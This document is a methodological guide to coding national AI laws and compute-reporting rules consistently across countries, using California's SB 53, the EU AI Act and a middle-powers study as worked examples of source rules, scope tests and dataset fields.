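# How to code national AI policies and compute-reporting rules consistently across countries

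## What is being compared and why coders disagree

National AI policies are the laws, decrees, guidelines and strategies governments use to try to influence how companies and public bodies build and use artificial intelligence. To compare them across countries, researchers ask the same questions about each country's documents and record each answer as a score or a short code, such as "yes", "no" or "binding". Most efforts to manage the risks of the most capable AI models are still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report* (2026). But a few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law, and people want to know how those laws differ.

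Two careful coders can disagree about the same law if one codes whether it uses computing power and the other codes whether it requires companies to report it. This could happen with SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models. Asked whether the state requires AI companies to report computing power, one coder may write "yes" because the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so computing power determines which companies must comply. The other may write "no" because the law requires those companies to publish safety information and report dangerous incidents, not computing power. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the items a company must publish about a new model include its release date and the languages it supports, but no figure for computing power.

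### Training compute and compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each pass and adjustment requires many operations. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part.

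FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. By the same arithmetic, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year.

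Professionals confuse total operations with operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine frameworks for governing advanced AI, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second". This mistake can cause coding errors in a dataset because rules have used both measures. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked by President Trump, required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, for computing clusters above a certain speed.

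A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies, or is presumed to apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. Lawmakers like such thresholds for practical reasons, which Heim and Koessler set out. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can check the figure. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. A supporting statement for SB 53, in a bill analysis for the California Legislature, relies on this last point and describes the companies above the threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on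 training. The enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to use similar criteria in its annual review of the definitions, favouring ones that a developer can apply early, that are simple, and that other parties can verify.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Some models trained with little compute may be risky, some trained with a great deal may be harmless, and as training methods improve, the same compute produces more capable models. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, which would generally determine the safety measures. This filter has probably become less precise since they wrote. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training and from letting it use more computing power while it answers, although larger training runs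 still help.

A threshold determines whom a law covers, but the duties are set out elsewhere in the text, so a coder who has found only the threshold doesn't yet know what the law requires anyone to report. The EU requires notice to the European Commission when a model crosses its threshold, while California requires safety documents and incident reports from those its threshold covers.

### Four sources of disagreement

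An instrument is a whole governing document, such as a statute, guideline, strategy or bill. SB 53 is an instrument. A provision is a single passage of an instrument that creates a duty, ban, power or recommendation, such as SB 53's requirement to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A coder is the person or language model that reads the text and assigns the values. The coding guide, or codebook, is the shared document that defines each question, lists the permitted answers and gives rules for borderline cases.

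Coders may disagree because they have read different texts, even when each reports correctly on what they read. Suppose the question is whether the European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to use outside evaluators. A coder who reads only the AI Act will answer no. A coder who also reads the Code of Practice, a voluntary document explaining how companies can meet the Act's duties, will find that signatories must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. CSIS describes both documents.

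Summaries of a law add to the disagreement because they can contradict each other. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts SB 53's threshold several orders of magnitude above current models and concludes that no model meets it. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the threshold as of May 2026 and around fifteen more within a factor of ten below it. If those estimates are even roughly right, Brookings is wrong. CSIS, in turn, gets the law's start date wrong. It gives January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives January 1, 2026. CSIS may have confused the start date with the statute's 2027 dates for the first annual reports and reviews by state agencies. To prevent such disagreements, a project needs source rules, fixed before coding starts, that say which kinds of document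 count and whether a summary may ever stand in for the law.

Two coders may choose the right law but read different versions of it. California's SB 53, for example, changed considerably before it was enacted. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a bill with mandatory annual third-party audits from 2030. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text, which leaves outside evaluation optional. A later analysis for the California Legislature records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The range of companies covered also changed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that defined a "large developer" by compute alone, whereas the enacted law also uses annual revenue.

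Old drafts of bills stay online and look much like law. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), an unedited assessment of SB 53 by a language model, dates from August 2025, a month before the governor signed the bill. Its index of defined terms includes "dangerous capability", which the enacted law does not define. Rules keep changing after a bill passes. California now also has two laws on AI auditors, though neither requires developers to undergo an audit, as Moses notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). On November 18, 2026, the state released recommendations for further AI safety legislation, which Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Each code therefore needs the date of the version it is based on, and the project needs a cut-off date after which new developments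 are left for the next edition.

Neither of these remedies resolves the California dispute over compute reporting, because the two coders read the same version of the text and disagreed about what "compute reporting" means. The term could cover any law with a compute threshold, or only a law that obliges someone to disclose an amount. It could also include a duty to declare that a model has crossed the threshold without saying by how much, as in the EU. "Training compute" is also ambiguous. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, while SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a coder who applies the researchers' definition to California's law could leave out a model that the law covers. In 2024 this would seldom have mattered, since fine-tuning usually added about one percent to the total. It may matter more now that developers get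 more of their gains from later stages.

A coding guide settles such questions by giving every coder the same definition. One workable definition of a compute-reporting rule is a rule that requires someone to tell an authority about computing power used or held, or that a model has crossed a compute threshold. Under that definition, the coder who wrote "no" for California has the better case.

Coders who share the same text, version and definition can still disagree about whether a law requires developers to tell an authority that they have crossed a compute threshold. Under California's SB 53, only a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model above the threshold or has started to, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company that files a required report therefore also reveals that it is a frontier developer. One coder may say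 that revealing this by implication is not the same as having a duty to report it, while another may say that it counts because the state gets the information either way. The remedy is calibration, in which coders independently code the same passages, compare their answers, discuss the differences and agree on a rule before they continue. They then add the rule to the coding guide so that the question doesn't have to be argued again.

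It helps to find the cause of a disagreement before trying to fix it. If two coders have read different drafts, joint practice won't solve the problem, because they could agree only if one of them abandoned a correct reading of their own draft. Texts and dates are the easiest things to check, so it makes sense to check them before debating what a word means.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or one coder at different times, give the same text the same code. Validity is the degree to which a code captures the feature of law or policy it is meant to measure, and coding can be reliable without being valid.

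Suppose two coders both rely on CSIS's comparison and record that SB 53 covers only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The enacted law, however, requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. The $500 million threshold only determines which developers have heavier additional duties, such as writing and following a safety framework. Both codes are therefore wrong, but because they match, comparing them only with each other would not reveal the error.

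Disagreement between coders is reliable evidence of error, because when they give incompatible answers to the same question about the same text, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, especially when they share a source, a teacher or a language model.

### Who compares AI policies, and in what form

Think tanks, universities, intergovernmental bodies and volunteer research groups all produce comparisons. CSIS wrote its comparison partly to show Congress what a federal law might borrow from the states, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies can use these comparisons to find out which rules apply to them, and researchers can use them to test claims that countries are converging. If a comparison wrongly says that California already has compute reporting, a legislator who wants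 to copy the rule will find no such clause in the law.

Document archives stay closest to the law's wording. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, stores a plain-text copy of each document with a summary, key dates and thematic tags. The tags help readers find laws on a subject, but they don't establish what a law requires. A second editor had not yet reviewed the tags on the SB 53 page.

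Trackers and inventories cover more countries with less text. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, for example, has 89 country profiles. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such inventories often list a country's instruments and their status but leave out what duties the instruments impose, who bears those duties and how legally binding they are. Two countries that each have one AI law look the same in an inventory like this, even if one law binds developers and the other sets up a committee.

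Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI-related bills passed in the G20 countries between 2016 and 2025: 25 in the United States, 17 in South Korea and, apparently, one in China. The count leaves out rules issued by regulators, such as China's mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content, which the same chapter mentions. Read as a ranking of regulatory effort, it would therefore make China look as if it had hardly regulated AI. Stanford HAI warns that a large law with many AI provisions counts once, that volume does not measure significance, and that the numbers may not match earlier ones because the method has changed since the 2025 edition. It also cautions that its map of national AI strategies records what governments have published, not whether they carried it out.

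Provision-level maps divide instruments into passages and record who must do what under each one and whether it is binding. This takes far more labour than an inventory but shows things an inventory cannot. For example, Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped sit in binding law. A high count of provisions shows that a subject gets a lot of text, not that its obligations are strong. Schwab and colleagues also built their categories partly from EU law, and they acknowledge that the EU's full coverage reflects the framework's origin as much as the content of EU law. Even complete agreement among five coders would not have revealed this validity problem.

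Scored indices are the furthest removed from the text. The Global Index on Responsible AI scores whole countries, while Stanford Law School's exercise scored a single bill. Indices attract attention because readers can rank and chart the scores. But each score combines many judgements, and readers cannot trace it back to a provision unless the publisher releases the underlying codes and weights.

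## Choosing the texts and setting common source rules

Without common source rules, differences between countries partly reflect how thoroughly each coder searched. If the coder for South Korea reads decrees and guidance while the coder for Chile reads only statutes, South Korea will appear to regulate more, even if neither coder misreads anything. The rules must therefore specify which jurisdictions the project covers, which kinds of instrument count, when the search closes and which version of each text the coders use.

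### Which jurisdictions

A jurisdiction is a territory or body with its own legal rules, and jurisdictions overlap. A company in Paris has to follow both French and EU law, and one in San Francisco has to follow federal, state and city law. When a rule applies at several levels, coders need to know where to record it.

EU law causes the most trouble because the AI Act is a single law that applies directly in all 27 member states. If a project covers those 27 countries and 13 others, and enters the Act's compute threshold under each member state, it will report that at least 27 of its 40 countries, or 68 percent, have such a threshold. A reader may mistake this for worldwide agreement, although the 27 entries reflect one EU decision. If the project instead enters the Act only under "European Union", France appears to have no threshold, and a French developer who consults the table may conclude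 that it has nothing to notify.

Schwab and colleagues gave the EU its own row and recorded only domestic instruments for France and Germany, the two member states in their sample. Neither country's domestic law requires anyone to report serious AI incidents, but EU law imposes that duty in both. They used a different rule when checking that their sample spanned a wide range of countries. For that check, they scored each country partly on its AI legislation and gave France and Germany the higher of their domestic and EU scores, so EU law counted in their favour, but only once. Both rules are defensible because the first records what a country's own legislature has written and the second reflects what law applies on its territory. A dataset can support both if it stores EU law once, links each member state to it and marks every code as domestic or inherited. An analyst can then count either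 way without recoding.

Federal countries need the same treatment. Coding the United States as "yes" because of California's SB 53 would wrongly attribute the law to the federal government, but coding it as "no" would leave out a law that applies to several of the largest AI companies. Separate rows for states solve this, provided the project says which states it searched. Schwab and colleagues mapped three units below the national level: New South Wales, the Emirate of Dubai, and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own regulations. If they record that Canada lacks a rule, Quebec may still have one.

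The choice of countries also limits what a comparison can find. Schwab and colleagues study "AI middle powers", defined as jurisdictions where no company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though outside estimates put their compute below that threshold. The researchers also chose countries partly by which languages they could read. Their sample suits a study of how countries govern models built elsewhere, but a project on compute reporting that used it would leave out the United States and China, where companies build most of the models that a high threshold could cover.

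### Which instruments

A project that reads only statutes, which are easy to find and certainly law, will miss the rules that ministries and regulators make under them. For example, a statute may require developers above a threshold to notify a ministry but leave the threshold to a decree. A coder who reads only the statute will then record the duty without the threshold. Schwab and colleagues treat South Korea's 2025 Framework Act on AI and its 2026 Enforcement Decree as two instruments, and their database has a field for linking a decree to its parent law.

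Guidance and strategies fill in much of the rest, since most of what governments publish on AI isn't binding. Coders may count recommendations as duties, so each instrument needs a label for its legal form. Bills also need a label for their status. Those before the legislatures of Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would all require AI providers to assess risks, but none had passed when Schwab and colleagues closed their search. Including these bills shows where the countries may be heading, but without status labels, Kenya and Nigeria would look like two of the strictest regulators in the world.

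Voluntary commitments are the hardest to classify. Schwab and colleagues exclude promises by companies, because a company has no mandate to govern. They include a voluntary code only if following it creates a formal legal presumption that a company is meeting a binding duty. By their own analysis, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI creates no such presumption, which the AI Act reserves for official technical standards. They still include the Code, probably because Appendix B limits the exclusion to codes whose issuer has no governing role, and the European Commission backs this one. A coder who missed that qualification would have excluded the most detailed rules for AI models in the sample.

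They also leave out court judgments, defence and national security. They exclude the last two, with good reason, because governments often keep instruments in these areas secret, so a search of public records could never establish that a rule doesn't exist.

### Closing date and version

Schwab and colleagues collected and coded their texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and accepted instruments published up to the last day. A closing date like this keeps countries comparable only if someone checks each one for new texts shortly before it. Taiwan, for example, published its AI Risk Classification Framework on 7 July. A researcher who finished Taiwan in June and did not search again would have missed it, and the study would have compared Taiwan's rules as of June with Korea's as of late July.

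The alternative is to keep adding texts with no cutoff date. The collection then stays current for longer, but people who download it in different months work from different texts, so anyone who publishes a count from it has to give the download date.

Coders who agree on the law and the date may still use different official texts, because many governments publish both the law as first passed and a consolidated version that includes later amendments. The text as passed suits a study of what legislators agreed to in a given year, and the consolidated text suits a comparison of current duties. A table that mixes the two will present differences between years as differences between countries. For example, Schwab and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the EU's AI Act, deleted the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. A coder who uses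 the Act as published in 2024 will still find that power there. Consolidated versions can also be out of date, so the coder should check for amending laws that haven't yet been included.

### How Schwab and colleagues searched

Their corpus contains 101 instruments from twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU. Five researchers divided the jurisdictions among themselves and used the OECD's AI Policy Navigator and UNESCO's country profiles for orientation. They then went to each country's own sources: official gazettes (the journals in which governments publish laws), statute databases, decrees, and the guidance and websites of ministries and regulators responsible for AI. They added an instrument to the dataset only after someone had checked it against the authoritative text. Summaries, commentary and news reports did not count as sources.

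The researchers all used the same search terms, in the language of each source. One group of terms consisted of names for the technology, such as "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model". The other covered the study's four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. The researchers ran every term for every country, whether or not they expected to find relevant rules there. Otherwise, someone who believes that Peru has no AI rules will tend to search less there, find less and take that as confirmation.

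Another team couldn't repeat the search exactly, because the paper introduces its list of terms for the four subjects with "including (but not limited to)". The list also has no terms for computing power. A project on compute-reporting rules would have to add terms such as "floating-point operations" and "computing cluster" and search sources outside this study's scope, such as rules for data centres, cloud providers and chip exports.

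A search counted as complete once the researcher had checked every class of source for the country, and an outside expert had read the resulting report and named no further instruments.

### One treaty through the scope test

Schwab and colleagues used an eight-step test to decide whether each candidate document belonged in the corpus. The most surprising exclusion was the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and its Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. The steps apply to the Convention as follows.

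1. **Jurisdiction.** The coder confirms that the instrument concerns a jurisdiction in the sample. Eight of them negotiated or signed the Convention, so the test continues.
2. **Definition.** The coder looks for a definition of general-purpose AI or of a recognised type of it, such as generative AI. Article 2 of the Convention defines only AI systems in general, so the Convention fails this step, but it can still qualify at step 5.
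3. **Strategy.** National strategies, action plans and white papers skip step 4, because they rarely give orders. A treaty is none of these.
4. **Prescription.** At least one passage must direct an identified actor to do something. The Convention presumably passes, since it places obligations on the states that join it.
5. **Subject and risk.** The coder looks for provisions on any of the four subjects that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI. Two risks qualify automatically: loss of human control over AI, and AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Coders check for these two first, because a broadly worded instrument may contain such a passage and still look irrelevant at first glance. The Convention mentions neither. Article 16 deals with risks and impacts, but of AI systems at large.
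6. **Currency.** Expired, withdrawn and wholly superseded instruments drop out.
7. **Legal form.** The coder classes the instrument as hard law, soft law, strategy or non-binding.
8. **Decision.** The coder records whether the instrument is in scope, and in which class.

An instrument must pass either step 2 or step 5. The Convention fails both, so it is excluded regardless of the last three steps.

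That result is right for a study of general-purpose AI, because the treaty adds no duty aimed at such models, but it would be wrong for a study of which countries have accepted any binding duty on AI. A project can reuse this test, but it has to rewrite steps 2 and 5 for its own question. For compute reporting, the coder might ask at step 2 whether the text contains a compute threshold and at step 5 whether it requires anyone to report computing power.

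Some of the steps still need judgement. At step 5, the coder must separate provisions that act on a risk specific to general-purpose AI from provisions that only mention one as background. When researchers were unsure, the team lead and a supervisor decided, and the team then clarified the rule. Recording these decisions as rules is useful because other people can then repeat them, but the decisions were still judgements. Schwab and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that they included or excluded no instrument on a judgement call.

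The sorting at step 7 can also go wrong. The paper's main text counts Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs how courts use AI, as a binding instrument, but its reference list labels it soft law.

A better way to address doubts about scope is to change the inclusion rule and check whether the findings hold. Twelve of the 101 instruments had qualified only because they define a type of general-purpose AI, usually generative AI, by what it produces. Schwab and colleagues removed these twelve, which contain 12 percent of the provisions they found, and reran their main analyses. The pattern held and became somewhat clearer. This check takes little work once the data exist, and it shows readers how much the findings depend on a disputed boundary.

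### Recording what a search did not find

Most comparisons leave a blank where they have found nothing, and a blank can mean several things. Schwab and colleagues record a confirmed absence only when a researcher has completed the whole search for a country and found no provision. If the researcher couldn't finish, or wasn't satisfied that the search had found the relevant material, the entry is "coverage uncertain" and someone has to return to it. An unfinished project also needs the value "not searched" for countries and subjects that nobody has reached yet, so that readers don't mistake these gaps for findings.

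South Africa is an example of a confirmed absence. The researchers searched its statutes, regulatory guidance and strategy documents, consulted an expert, and found no instrument that passed the scope test. They name one candidate, the withdrawn Draft National AI Policy. It would have set up an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, according to Channel NewsAsia's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. The government published it for comment on 10 April 2026. On 26 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing it because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

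Schwab and colleagues accordingly date the withdrawal to April, but two later dates are possible. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports the Cabinet's approval on 5 June. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes the formal notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June, which took effect on publication. The choice makes no difference for a study that closed on 30 July. Had the study closed at the end of May, coders would have recorded the policy as withdrawn if they relied on the minister, but as a draft still open for comment if they relied on the Gazette. Under a rule that a status changes when the official act takes effect, the withdrawal date is 12 June.

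Researchers who code a confirmed absence also need to list the documents they opened and rejected. South Africa, for example, had an earlier document, the National AI Policy Framework. *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* (Timcke, Schroeder and Haller, 2024) describes it as a first step towards a national policy or an AI act. The Framework may well fail the scope test, but readers who know of it will want to see that it was tested and, if it failed, at which step. The article also gives one reason to take dates from official texts, since it is dated November 2024 but puts the Framework's release in the third quarter of 2025.

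A finding that a country has no AI policy can go out of date. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported in September that Malatsi had promised a new draft by March. The entry "Confirmed absent as of 30 July 2026" will stay true whatever he publishes, but "South Africa has no AI policy" may not.

When a provision is absent, coders should also record whether it is missing from a single instrument or from the jurisdiction's rules as a whole. Schwab and colleagues' dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but their summary table has only 25 empty cells, each standing for a jurisdiction with nothing on one of the four subjects. The counts presumably differ because most of the 205 records concern single instruments, such as a guideline with no reporting duty in a country that has one in another instrument. Counting all 205 as gaps in national law would overstate the number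 of gaps about eightfold.

### AGORA's boundary

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, sets a different scope. The archive includes documents that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Screeners could disagree about what those words cover, so they are given more specific rules. A document doesn't qualify if it mentions AI only in a preamble or in passing. It can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence" if it deals with, say, automated decisions or self-driving vehicles. AGORA excludes older general laws, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, even where they apply to AI, but it would include a new regulation that applied that act to discriminatory AI.

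The two corpora would differ even if both were complete. The Council of Europe's treaty fails the middle-powers test but seems to fit AGORA's rule. AGORA also splits very large laws, such as the annual US defence act, into separate documents for each part that concerns AI. Such a law counts once in a country's total in Stanford HAI's count of AI bills but could count ten times in AGORA.

AGORA is also far from complete. When Arnold and colleagues described it in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents (83 percent) were US federal laws and regulations or parts of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the current version still warns of a skew towards the United States. The Observatory, which runs the archive, aims to include all federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, but collects documents from US states and other countries case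 by case. A researcher can therefore learn something from the absence of a recent federal law, but a Kenyan law may be missing only because nobody has added it yet.

Two people review the tags on each AGORA document, but in 2024 only one person decided whether the document belonged in the archive. Screeners were encouraged to ask colleagues about hard cases, and Arnold and colleagues hoped to move to double screening when they had the staff. Wrongly rejected documents are harder for users to notice than wrong tags because they don't appear in the archive at all. If a project has the staff to double-check only one stage, there is a good case for using some of that effort on screening, at least on a sample of the rejected documents.

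### A source rule that coders can use

A project can fit its source rule on a page. Its core is an order of preference:

1. The official text from the gazette, statute database or issuing body, in the version in force on the closing date.
2. An official copy elsewhere, such as a PDF on a ministry's website, if the coder can't reach the official publication.
3. An unofficial full-text copy, such as AGORA's, which the coder flags and replaces when the official text turns up.
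4. Trackers, law-firm notes and news reports, which may lead a coder to a text but never supply a code.

A tracker can be an excellent place to start looking for texts. In *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Simpson, Denney and colleagues cover many countries for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, but state that they include only some jurisdictions and not every initiative within them.

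Copies need a flag because they can differ from the original without anyone noticing. The Observatory warns that AGORA's copies may be reformatted or out of date. Even a strict team can end up using one. Schwab and colleagues' reference for a report by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India links to a file on the website of MediaNama, a news outlet. The file may well be identical to the official one, but readers have to trust that it is.

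The project should save a copy of every text coders use, with its URL and retrieval date, because governments move and replace pages. Citations should give the article or section so that a second coder can find the sentence quickly. If a text isn't in the project's working language, the project should record the original wording beside the translation.

The rule also needs a status field that includes the date, which people often leave out. AGORA uses three values, "Proposed", "Enacted" and "Defunct", each with the date on which the document reached that status. "Enacted" covers both laws in force and laws yet to take effect, which is enough for browsing. A comparison of current duties should separate the two, as Schwab and colleagues do. The table shows how the record might look for two instruments that are no longer active.

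| Field | South Africa's draft policy | US Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | 10 April 2026 | 30 October 2023 |
| Official citation | Government Notice 3880, Gazette 54477 | Executive Order 14110 |
| Status | Withdrawn | Revoked |
| Status since | 12 June 2026 | 20 January 2025 |
| Proof of status | Withdrawal notice, Gazette of 12 June 2026 | Executive Order 14148, Federal Register vol. 90, p. 8237 |

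Each record also needs the date someone last checked the status, in a separate field from the date the status changed. If there is only one date field, coders will eventually enter the wrong date.

### Texts the team cannot read

Translation affects which texts researchers find, as well as how they code them. "Foundation model" may have several equivalents in another language, or none that lawmakers use, and a search for the wrong term can return nothing even if the country has a relevant rule. Before recording that a country has no rule, a researcher should ask a lawyer or official from that country which words its laws use.

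Schwab and colleagues had nobody with a good command of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so they used back-translation for these languages. One language model translates the provision into English, another translates the English back into the original language, and comparing the result with the original shows where the meaning has shifted. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus and a model from the French company Mistral, flagged material differences for human review and took unresolved ones to experts. They also kept the original wording beside the English and recorded whether each translated text had passed the check. About one in six of their provision records (98 of 587) came from translated text.

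Back-translation is good at catching omissions, reversed negatives and wrong numbers, but it can miss an error that the second translation undoes. For a criterion such as whether a duty is binding, this kind of error matters most. In German administrative law, a provision that an authority "soll" do something binds the authority in ordinary cases and permits exceptions only in unusual ones. A translator may write "should", and a second translator may turn "should" back into "soll". The two German texts then match, but a coder who reads only the English records a recommendation.

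Back-translation is also hard to check, because a team that needs it can't read the result. A team that doesn't know Korean has to rely on a model or an outside reader to tell whether two Korean sentences mean the same thing. Adding two independent English translations helps, because the team can see for itself where one has "must" and the other has "should". For words that carry legal force, a short glossary from a lawyer in each country is probably more useful than either check. An official English version helps with reading, but in most countries only the original is law.

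### An outdated tracker

ThinkTech's *AI Policy Tracker* shows how a policy's status can mislead when it has no date. ThinkTech dates its last review to April 2026 and promises monthly reviews, but the tracker lists US Executive Order 14110 as "Active". That order, which made developers of powerful models report to the federal government, had been revoked fifteen months earlier, on 20 January 2025. The Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the revoking order, and a letter to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms the revocation by name.

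The same page lists Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as "Proposed". Bill C-27, which contained the act, died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, as DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reported two days later. A coder who relied on the tracker would therefore have recorded North America as having one national instrument in force and another pending, when it no longer had either.

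The mistake was harder to spot because the page gave a single review date for all its entries, rather than showing when each was last checked. A link to the official text would not have been enough either, because an order can remain online unchanged after a president revokes it. To establish that an instrument is still in force, the coder has to look for later documents that cite it. The coder can also test an unfamiliar tracker in a few minutes by looking up two or three instruments whose current status they already know.

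## Breaking a compute-reporting rule into separate fields

Suppose a project codes computing power in a single yes-or-no column headed "Compute-reporting rule". The European Union gets a yes, because developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 also gets a yes, although the only compute figure it expressly required was the capacity of computing clusters. South Korea gets a no, because its law has a compute threshold but doesn't require anyone to report compute. Japan also gets a no, because its 2025 AI Promotion Act has no compute threshold.

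The column therefore groups South Korea with Japan, and anyone who wants to know which countries use a threshold has to reread every text. It also doesn't show why coders disagree about a law such as California's. With a separate field for each question, they may find that they agree on nine answers and differ on one.

### What a threshold does

A law can use computing power in three ways. It can require someone to report an amount, such as the number of operations in a training run or the capacity of a data centre (a compute report). It can require someone to notify an authority that a model has crossed a threshold (a threshold notice). Or it can use the threshold only to decide who owes other duties, such as publishing a safety plan (a scope threshold). Only the first two are compute-reporting rules under the definition given earlier.

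The coder distinguishes compute reports, threshold notices and scope thresholds by what the filing must state. If it must state an amount of computing power, the duty is a compute report. If it must state that a model has crossed a threshold, or that someone is training a model that will, the duty is a threshold notice. If a company could complete the filing without stating either, the law has only a scope threshold. For example, an incident report under California's SB 53 describes an incident, so the law has only a scope threshold, even though filing the report reveals that the company is above it.

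New York is harder to code. Under the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most capable models, large developers above the threshold must register with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The registration can name the company and its owners but omit compute, so by this test New York also has a scope threshold. But the state still learns which developers have crossed the threshold, even if no incident occurs. A project that studies what governments know rather than what laws require could reasonably code New York differently, and either choice works provided all coders follow the same rule.

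The EU has more than one kind of compute duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to notify the Commission and include the information "necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition. The article doesn't mention a figure, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice should give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider arrived at it.

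The Commission's reading is natural, since a provider could hardly demonstrate that it had crossed a numerical threshold without giving a number. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The safest coding is to record a threshold notice under binding law and a compute report under guidance, each with its own source. A single entry of "compute report, binding" would attribute to the Act a requirement stated in the guidelines.

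Coders who start their search from the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can easily miss the other EU duty, which also covers many models far below that threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, the computational resources they used in training. This is also a compute report, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers submit it only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Providers of some open-source models are exempt.

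### The field list

Each row in the dataset should hold one duty, since a single law can contain several. The fields are:

1. Kind of duty: compute report, threshold notice or scope threshold.
2. Threshold and unit, copied from the text, or "no threshold".
3. Effect of crossing: whether the threshold defines the class of models or only creates a presumption, and whether an authority can designate a model below it.
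4. Operations that count: pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and anything else the text names.
5. Added conditions, such as revenue, cost, type of data or the location of the machines.
6. Who reports what to whom.
7. Deadline, with the event that starts the clock.
8. Consequence of not complying.
9. Legal status, with dates.
10. The article, section or paragraph behind each value.

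The last field needs a separate entry for each value because, as with the EU notice, the threshold may come from a statute and the counting rule from guidance. Headings are worth recording alongside paragraph numbers because cross-references can give the wrong number. In the July 2025 text of the Commission's guidelines, several are off by three. For example, a passage on modified models cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of training compute, which is in paragraph 118.

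### Thresholds that look alike

Schwab and colleagues record any numeric threshold word for word, together with its metric. The metric matters because the same number can serve different purposes, and a coder who records only the number could wrongly match two different rules. In the Commission's guidelines, 10²³ FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose. In Executive Order 14110, 10²³ operations was the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

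The type of operation can also differ. SB 53 and the executive order count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. The Commission's guidelines count every floating-point operation equally, regardless of its precision. Developers increasingly train with less precise numbers to save time, and without that guidance someone could argue that a low-precision operation is only a fraction of a full one.

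A rule's compute threshold can change between versions. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, the draft proposed 10²² FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, and the final text raised this to 10²³. The Commission explains in a footnote that it based the first figure partly on models from academic groups and other non-commercial developers, which it decided were not representative of the models the AI Act should cover.

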